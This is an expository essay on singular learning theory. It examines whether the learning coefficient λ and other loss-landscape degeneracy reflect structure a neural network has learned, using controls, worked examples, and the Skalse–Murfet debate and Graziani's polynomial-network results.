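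When a network can't fit its targets, λ for the behavioural loss can be lower than λ for the training loss. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that it is always at least as high, because weights with zero behavioural loss must all have the same training loss. That reason is correct, but λ also depends on how fast each loss rises away from its minimum. For example, if a network with one weight w always outputs w² and the target is −1, the training loss is (w² + 1)². This rises from its minimum at w = 0 as 2w², so λ is 1/2. The behavioural loss is w⁴, so its λ is only 1/4. At a perfect fit with squared loss, the two losses are identical.

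This measure leaves most trivial degeneracy in place. Rescaling a unit, changing the weights of a dead unit, or changing a weight on an input that is always zero doesn't change the outputs on the training data, so these directions remain flat. But we can compute L_B without correct answers, so we can use any inputs. If we let the constant inputs vary, any degeneracy that depended on their being constant disappears.

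Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the behavioural loss but did not measure its λ in a large trained network. Scherlis and Belrose used a related idea, a limit on how far the predictions may change, to estimate volumes for a Pythia model.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

An untrained network of the same architecture can serve as a control because it has the same generic symmetries and receives the same inputs, but has learned nothing. If a measurement shows the same pattern before and after training, training did not produce it. Adam and colleagues used this control for the covariance between losses and found that pictures were not grouped before training. Groups then emerged from coarse to fine, with animals and things separating first and dogs forming their own cluster later. The results also depend on the sampler's localization strength.

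Random weights are not a minimum of the training loss, which makes λ difficult to measure for an untrained network. They are a minimum of the behavioural loss, so we can use that instead. Near typical random weights, the behavioural loss rises quadratically in k directions and is flat in the others, so its λ is k/2. Counting the independent columns of the Jacobian gives the same baseline. For models too large for an exact count, an LLC estimate for the behavioural loss of the untrained network could therefore serve as the baseline, and would include the sampler's errors.

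Another possible control is to train the same network on the same inputs with the labels randomly shuffled. The network then has to memorize the labels because there is no rule to learn. The inputs span the same dimensions in both cases, so a difference in λ at equal training loss must come from the labels or from chance differences between the runs. But the difference need not come from the algorithm, because memorizing may use more units, which would leave the network with correct labels with more dead units and therefore a lower λ. We would have to prune both networks and compare each with its own baseline.

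| Method | What it removes | What it misses | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed baseline | Generic symmetries and input dimensions that never vary | The cause of any remaining gap | Theorems for polynomial networks |
| Pruning, then measuring λ | Dead, idle and duplicate units | Redundancy spread over many units | Proposed; researchers have pruned trained networks without measuring λ |
| Same architecture and data | Generic symmetries and the effect of the inputs' span | Dead units and differences in rank | Toy models and small transformers |
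| Dividing out symmetries | Generic symmetries and the effect of weight scale | Dead units, spare capacity and the data | Small trained ReLU networks |
| Weight-refined LLC | Degeneracy that involves weights outside the chosen part | Whether a part is simple or merely unimportant | Trained language model with about 3 million weights |
| Data-refined LLC | Nothing by itself, but it shows which degeneracy depends on the data | The weights may not be at a minimum on the new data | The same language model |
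| Behavioural loss | Different functions with equal loss | Symmetries, dead units and the data, unless the inputs change | Proposed for λ |
| Untrained network | Patterns due to the architecture and the inputs | Units that died during training | Image classifier, for covariances between losses |
| Shuffled labels | Effects of the architecture and the inputs | Differences in the number of busy units | Proposed for λ |

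### Two explanations for network B

After pruning, network B is still 15 below its baseline, which corresponds to 30 flat directions beyond the rescalings. These could come from a learned algorithm. Suppose 11 of B's 20 units form synchronized blocks of four, four and three units, and the units in each block switch on together because they implement the same condition. A block of k units has k² − k flat directions beyond the rescalings, so the three blocks have 12 + 12 + 6 = 30 such directions in total.

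Suppose instead that B's training data differ from A's. In B's data, the tenth input is always zero, so each of the 20 units has one free weight. Ten of the units respond only to one type of example, in which the ninth input is zero, so each of those ten has a second free weight. This again gives 30 flat directions and λ = 135. At least 20 of the 30 have nothing to do with the algorithm. The other 10 are harder to classify because they depend on both the data and how the units have specialized.

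Pruning can't distinguish the two explanations, because B has no dead or duplicate units in either case. The other measurements can:

| Measurement on network B | Synchronized blocks | Inputs that don't vary |
|---|---|---|
| λ on B's training data | 135 | 135 |
| Baseline from random weights on B's data | 150 | 140 |
| Sum of the refined coefficients of the 20 units | 150 | 135 |
| λ for the behavioural loss when the ninth and tenth inputs vary freely | 135 | 150 |

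With synchronized blocks, each unit has the full coefficient of 7.5 when the others are frozen, provided that the inputs that switch it on vary in all ten dimensions. The unit coefficients add up to 15 more than λ because the degeneracy requires several units to move together. When the degeneracy comes from inputs that don't vary, each free weight belongs to a single unit. Ten units then have a coefficient of 7 and ten have 6.5, which add up to 135, exactly λ.

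The result in the last row depends on choosing the right inputs to replace. The blocks remain after the change if the conditions that synchronize the units don't involve the ninth and tenth inputs. Replacing all ten inputs with random numbers would probably have stopped the units from switching on together, removing the learned degeneracy along with the trivial kind.

Even the result in the first column does not prove that the network learned an algorithm, because synchronization can be accidental. Someone would still have to check when B's units switch on.

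## Is trivial degeneracy a counterexample to the correspondence claim?

The measurements on network B can show where its extra flat directions come from. Whether degeneracy with a trivial cause counts against the correspondence claim is a separate question, and the answer depends on what exactly a defender claims. At least three statements go under that name:

1. All degeneracy reflects structure that the network has learned.
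2. Between solutions of one architecture on one dataset, differences in degeneracy reflect differences in learned structure.
3. Learned structure always leaves a trace in the geometry of the loss.

Under statements 1 and 2, degeneracy implies structure, so degeneracy with some other cause can refute them. Under statement 3, structure implies a trace, so only learned structure without a trace can refute it. Dead units and symmetries can't, because statement 3 allows degeneracy to have other causes. The formulation by Snikkers and colleagues, that the loss near a weight setting encodes its internal structure, is closest to statement 3.

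### Does all degeneracy reflect learned structure?

Trivial degeneracy is a counterexample if the claim is that all degeneracy comes from what a network has learned. A network with 320 parameters and random weights has learned nothing, but you can rescale each of its 20 hidden units without changing its output. GPT-2 small has more than a million flat directions from symmetries before its first training step. If the 10 inputs of the small network span only 8 dimensions, its first layer has another 40 flat directions, whatever its weights are.

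Proponents of the theory don't defend this statement either. In the interview with Filan, Murfet said that the rescaling symmetry is why you can look at a ReLU network and know that it is singular, and that if this were all there was to it, it would be "a boring technical thing". He is interested in how degeneracy varies from one region of weight space to another. He illustrated this with a loss that has minima at several heights, where the lowest uses all ten variables, the next nine and the next eight. Their λ values are 5, 4.5 and 4, so a Bayesian learner has to trade accuracy against degeneracy.

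Filan suggested that if symmetries were the only source of degeneracy, one could divide them out. Murfet agreed, but the concept of symmetry does not cover the other sources, such as the spare columns of a low-rank query-key block. He uses "degeneracy" for any case where different weights give the same function.

This remark also limits Murfet's reply. His distinction between boring and interesting degeneracy separates generic from parameter-dependent degeneracy. But much parameter-dependent degeneracy is also trivial, because it includes the effects of dead units and spare columns as well as anything the learned algorithm caused.

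### Do differences in degeneracy reflect learned structure?

Murfet's reply amounts to statement 2, since it concerns differences across the weight space of one model. How well the reply works depends on which kinds of trivial degeneracy cancel in such a comparison.

| Source of degeneracy | Does it cancel between two solutions of one architecture on one dataset? |
|---|---|
| Rescaling, attention symmetries, LayerNorm | Yes, at typical weight settings |
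| Raw inputs that span few dimensions | Yes, if all units are on for inputs that vary in the same dimensions |
| Hidden-layer inputs that span few dimensions | Only if the earlier layers of both networks produce the same number of dimensions |
| Dead units | Only if both networks have equally many in each layer |
| Spare units or spare columns | Only if the same weights are zero in both networks |

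The reply therefore covers generic symmetries but only part of the degeneracy from the data, because units can specialize. In one of the two explanations for network B, ten units responded only to examples whose ninth input was zero, which gave each a free weight. A network with the same data and less specialized units would not have those free weights. The reply also doesn't apply to comparisons between datasets. In the parentheses experiment, the gap between the LLC estimates for the two rules changed with the data while the weights stayed the same.

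The reply doesn't cover dead units. Four extra units in the 320-parameter network can be dead, have zero outgoing weights or duplicate working units. The network computes the same function in each case, but λ can be 120, 130 or 140. In the toy model of superposition, a dead output accounts for the whole gap between the 5-gon and the 6-gon.

Treating the number of units a network uses as something it has learned explains only some of these differences in λ. It explains why λ is 120 with four dead units and 150 with 20 working units, but not why λ is 120 in one network and 130 in another when both have 16 working units. In Muta and Imaizumi's example, λ is 7 or 10.5 for the same linear map, depending only on whether the incoming or the outgoing weights of the spare unit are zero. If that counts as a difference in learned structure, so does any other difference between two sets of weights, and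 no observation could refute the correspondence claim.

There is a good argument that spare units are still informative. A commenter on an online post discussed below imagines a network with four hidden units learning data generated by a network with three. The best solutions then have extra freedom because one unit is spare. They would lack that freedom if the data needed all four units. A Bayesian learner therefore finds data from a small network easier to fit, and this preference for simplicity comes from the trivial degeneracy of the spare unit.

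Kohn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their theorem that the Jacobian of a polynomial network of high degree loses rank exactly where some hidden unit is inactive or redundant. They present it as a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Each inactive or redundant unit adds at least min(a, b) − 1 dimensions to the set of weights that compute the same function, where a and b are the widths of the layers before and after the unit.

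Graziani combines the same theorem with his own result and finds that, above Kohn and colleagues' degree threshold, λ equals the baseline for every function that no smaller network of the same kind can compute or approximate arbitrarily well. Within that class, no special arrangement of the working units lowers λ.

### Skalse's polynomial model

Another objection to the claim doesn't involve idle units. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that a low λ need not mean a simple function. The post is about generalization, a trained network's ability to do well on new data, but its argument also bears on Hoogland's comparison of λ with the length of a program.

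Skalse's model has 15 weights and computes polynomials of degree 4:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data consist of the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers f(x) = 1 the simplest of them, but states that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest λ because more directions around it leave the function unchanged. A Bayesian learner with this model would then favour x⁴ over the simpler constant function.

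The exact values of λ don't support the example as it stands. With one data point, the loss depends only on f(1). The weight θ₁ changes f(1) directly, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. With enough varied inputs, the loss is a sum of five squared errors, one for each coefficient, up to constant factors. Each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, even if its target is zero, because a squared product such as a²b² has λ = 1/2 even where both weights are zero. λ is therefore 5/2 for every polynomial, and at a typical solution 10 of the 15 directions are flat.

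The five functions do differ in multiplicity, the number m that controls the logarithm in the volume formula. A squared product of k weights has multiplicity k at the point where all k are zero. When several such terms are summed, their values of m − 1 add. This gives the following values at the most degenerate solutions.

| Function | Weights in the non-zero product | λ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
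| 1 | 5 | 5/2 | 7 |
| x | 4 | 5/2 | 8 |
| x² | 3 | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 2 | 5/2 | 10 |
| x⁴ | 1 | 5/2 | 11 |

More weight settings come close to x⁴ than to 1, by a factor that grows as (log 1/ε)⁴. Skalse is right about the direction of the preference, but the preference is much weaker than it would be if λ differed.

A smaller model, f(x) = a⁵ + bx with weights a and b, shows this for λ itself. Near f(x) = x, the loss behaves like a¹⁰ + (b − 1)², so λ = 1/10 + 1/2 = 0.6. Near f(x) = 1, the loss is approximately quadratic in both weights, so λ = 1. The model f(x) = a + b⁵x can represent exactly the same straight lines, but now f(x) = x has λ = 1 and f(x) = 1 has λ = 0.6. Changing only how the weights describe the two functions reverses which one has the lower λ. Similarly, in Graziani's network with output b·aʳ·xʳ, the activation determines λ for the zero function.

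One proponent objected in the comments that Skalse's example is pathological because all its symmetries are generic, whereas the interesting ones exist only at some weight settings. λ is 5/2 everywhere, which supports this objection. But the two-weight model has no symmetry, since different weights always give different lines, and its λ still varies. The same proponent suggested measuring λ relative to the highest value the model allows. That doesn't help here, because the highest value is 1 in both versions and the two functions still swap order when ranked by λ.

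### What Murfet and Skalse agreed on

Murfet replied in the comments that λ measures how complex a distribution is to represent with the weights of a particular model, while Skalse's intuition concerns a complexity that doesn't depend on any model, such as Kolmogorov complexity. Murfet thinks the two are related but different. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the function, written from scratch, while λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the loss tolerance when the weights are already almost right. In the model a⁵ + bx, that number is about 0.6 near f(x) = x and 1 near f(x) = 1. Murfet readily accepted that someone could build a model in which refining the weights takes more bits near the simpler function than near the other.

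He also warned against treating λ as a measure of the size of a region of weight space. A wide basin can have a high λ, and its prior-weighted volume adds only a constant to the free energy, whereas λ multiplies log n.

Skalse answered that they did not disagree about any technical claim, and Murfet then separated two questions about generalization. The first is how a model with more weights than examples can generalize at all. Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, apart from open issues such as the gap between Bayesian learning and stochastic gradient descent. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize well on the data people care about. Murfet said that the theory gives no deep reason for this, and Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism.

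Skalse called the example artificial and said that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, although the theory doesn't prove it. Skalse and Murfet both expect the theory to be useful for understanding phase transitions, the abrupt changes in what a model learns. Murfet conceded that some introductory posts could lead readers to think the theory had explained why neural networks generalize.

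They still differed on where to look next. Murfet pointed to Watanabe's formula for the expected error of a weight setting drawn from the posterior, which is roughly L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is the loss at the solution and ν is the singular fluctuation, another quantity from Watanabe's theory. Explaining why networks generalize then means explaining why L₀, λ and ν are all low. Skalse accepted this but thinks that studying the map from weights to functions directly would get closer to an answer.

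Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to Skalse's premise that the theory ignores the map from weights to distributions. λ depends on that map, as well as on the data distribution and the prior. Foré pointed out that Skalse's own example relies on this dependence, since its complicated products of weights are supposed to lower λ.

The exchange supports restricting the correspondence claim to a single architecture. λ depends on both the function and how the weights parameterize it, so defenders can't treat it as the complexity of an algorithm in general. Within one architecture, λ may still track the algorithm, but defenders would have to show this for that architecture.

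### Does learned structure always leave a trace?

To test statement 3, we need two networks that compute the same thing in different ways and have the same geometry. Graziani's network with two layers of squaring units gives us such a pair. It can compute (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)² by squaring either x and y or x + y and x − y in its first layer, and λ = 4, the baseline, in both cases.

Graziani explains this with the shape of function space. Each output is a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables, which has 5 coefficients, so a pair of outputs is a point in a 10-dimensional space. The functions this network can compute form an 8-dimensional surface in that space. The surface is smooth at most points, but it can be singular, and some of its singular points don't come from smaller networks. Graziani calls these exceptional and proves that they can arise in only three ways:

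- At a cusp, the Jacobian loses rank at some weights that compute the function.
- At a node, unrelated sets of weights compute the same function, so several sheets of the surface can meet there.
- Nearby functions may require weights that grow without limit. For example, two units with outgoing weights 1/t and −1/t can approximate a function as t shrinks that no two units compute exactly.

In his later note, Graziani shows that of these only cusps lower λ. At a cusp, the bound for solutions where the Jacobian loses rank puts λ below the baseline. If an exceptional point has no cusp among its real solutions, λ equals the baseline and the multiplicity is 1, as for a typical function. This is because λ depends only on a small ball around one solution, and the weights in that ball reach only one sheet of the surface. The other sheets come from weights elsewhere. After a suitable change of coordinates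 in the weights and in function space, the network near such a solution is a linear projection, as it is near a typical one. So neither λ nor any other quantity that is unchanged by such coordinate changes can distinguish the two.

So λ doesn't always reflect learned structure. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Graziani checked nineteen architectures with two successive squaring layers of equal width, and in each, some function has at least three unrelated solutions. But the construction relies on the identity (x² + y²)² − (x² − y²)² = (2xy)², in which a difference of two squares is again a square. A version of Fermat's last theorem for polynomials rules out such identities for cubes and higher powers. Graziani conjectures that, for suitably reduced networks, exceptional points disappear once the activation degree is high enough for the widths. But he gives one example with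 a single hidden layer, 3 inputs, 14 units and activation z⁸, where a function has two solutions that share no units, at least over the complex numbers.

A defender can still argue that λ is the wrong quantity to compare, because the two solutions with λ = 4 allow different small changes to the function. In the network that squares x and y, slightly raising the second-layer weight on x² in the sum x² + y² adds a small multiple of x²(x² + y²) to the first output and leaves the second unchanged. In the network that squares x + y and x − y, both outputs use the unit that computes x² + y², so changing it changes both. Keeping the second output fixed would require cancelling an x⁴ term, but the only adjustment that contains x⁴ also adds a y⁴ term that nothing else can cancel. So no small change to this network's weights has the same first-order effect as the change in the first network.

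This difference is in which outputs can change together, and λ does not capture it. A measurement of how weight changes affect the response to each input separately, such as the covariances that Adam and colleagues compute, could in principle detect it. Statement 3 is false if "geometry" means λ, but it may hold if "geometry" includes responses to individual inputs.

Even the whole loss landscape can contain less information than the network's outputs. One commenter on Skalse's post suggested that everything relevant might already be in the landscape. Skalse first replied that with infinite data the landscape determines which function each weight setting computes, then withdrew this claim. The claim fails, for example, when the correct output is always zero. Models that output w·x and w·|x| then have the same loss at every w, on every input, but they compute different functions whenever w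 is not zero.

### What would make the claim testable?

A defender of the correspondence claim first has to define learned structure without using the geometry of the loss. Otherwise any difference in λ can count as structure, and no result could count against the claim. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying the role of each attention head without using λ.

The claim also has to predict something that a simpler count of weight settings would miss. The online post *My impression of singular learning theory* treats weights as numbers of finite precision, so that an architecture has a finite number of weight settings, and defines a function as simple if a large share of the settings compute it. This count already explains why learners favour degenerate solutions. The author asked what λ adds to this and wrote in the comments that knowing it led to no new predictions about neural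 networks.

A commenter replied with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and the target zero. The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and according to singular learning theory, the posterior concentrates where both are zero. The author answered that the counting argument gives the same result, because more parameter settings near that point round to the zero function. He also asked why it matters which weights are likely, since all these solutions compute the same function.

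For generalization, it is fair to ask why it matters which weights a network has. The reason is clearer for the correspondence claim, which is about networks that behave alike but may work differently inside. But the crossing in this example only separates different ways for a weight to have no effect. To support the correspondence claim, the geometry would have to separate mechanisms that are all in use.

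A testable version of the correspondence claim could be limited to networks with the same architecture, training data, loss, number of working units and matrix ranks. Among these networks, a named measurement, taken at a stated loss scale with stated sampler settings, would have to predict which of several independently identified mechanisms each network uses, and do so better than weight norms and the loss increase when parts of the network are removed. The claim would fail if networks with different mechanisms regularly gave the same measurement, or if measurements differed as much between networks with the same mechanism as between networks with different mechanisms.

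If the measurement is λ, the claim can hold only as a statistical tendency, because Graziani's two solutions have different mechanisms but equal λ. No comparable counterexample is known when the measurement is responses to individual inputs.

The transformers that classify parentheses would suit such a test, because their answers on the excluded sequences show which of the two rules they use. Researchers could prune the dead and duplicate units, match the networks for size, and try to predict the rule from geometry measured on the training data alone. They would have to choose the dataset in advance, because the gap between the LLC estimates depends on which dataset they use.
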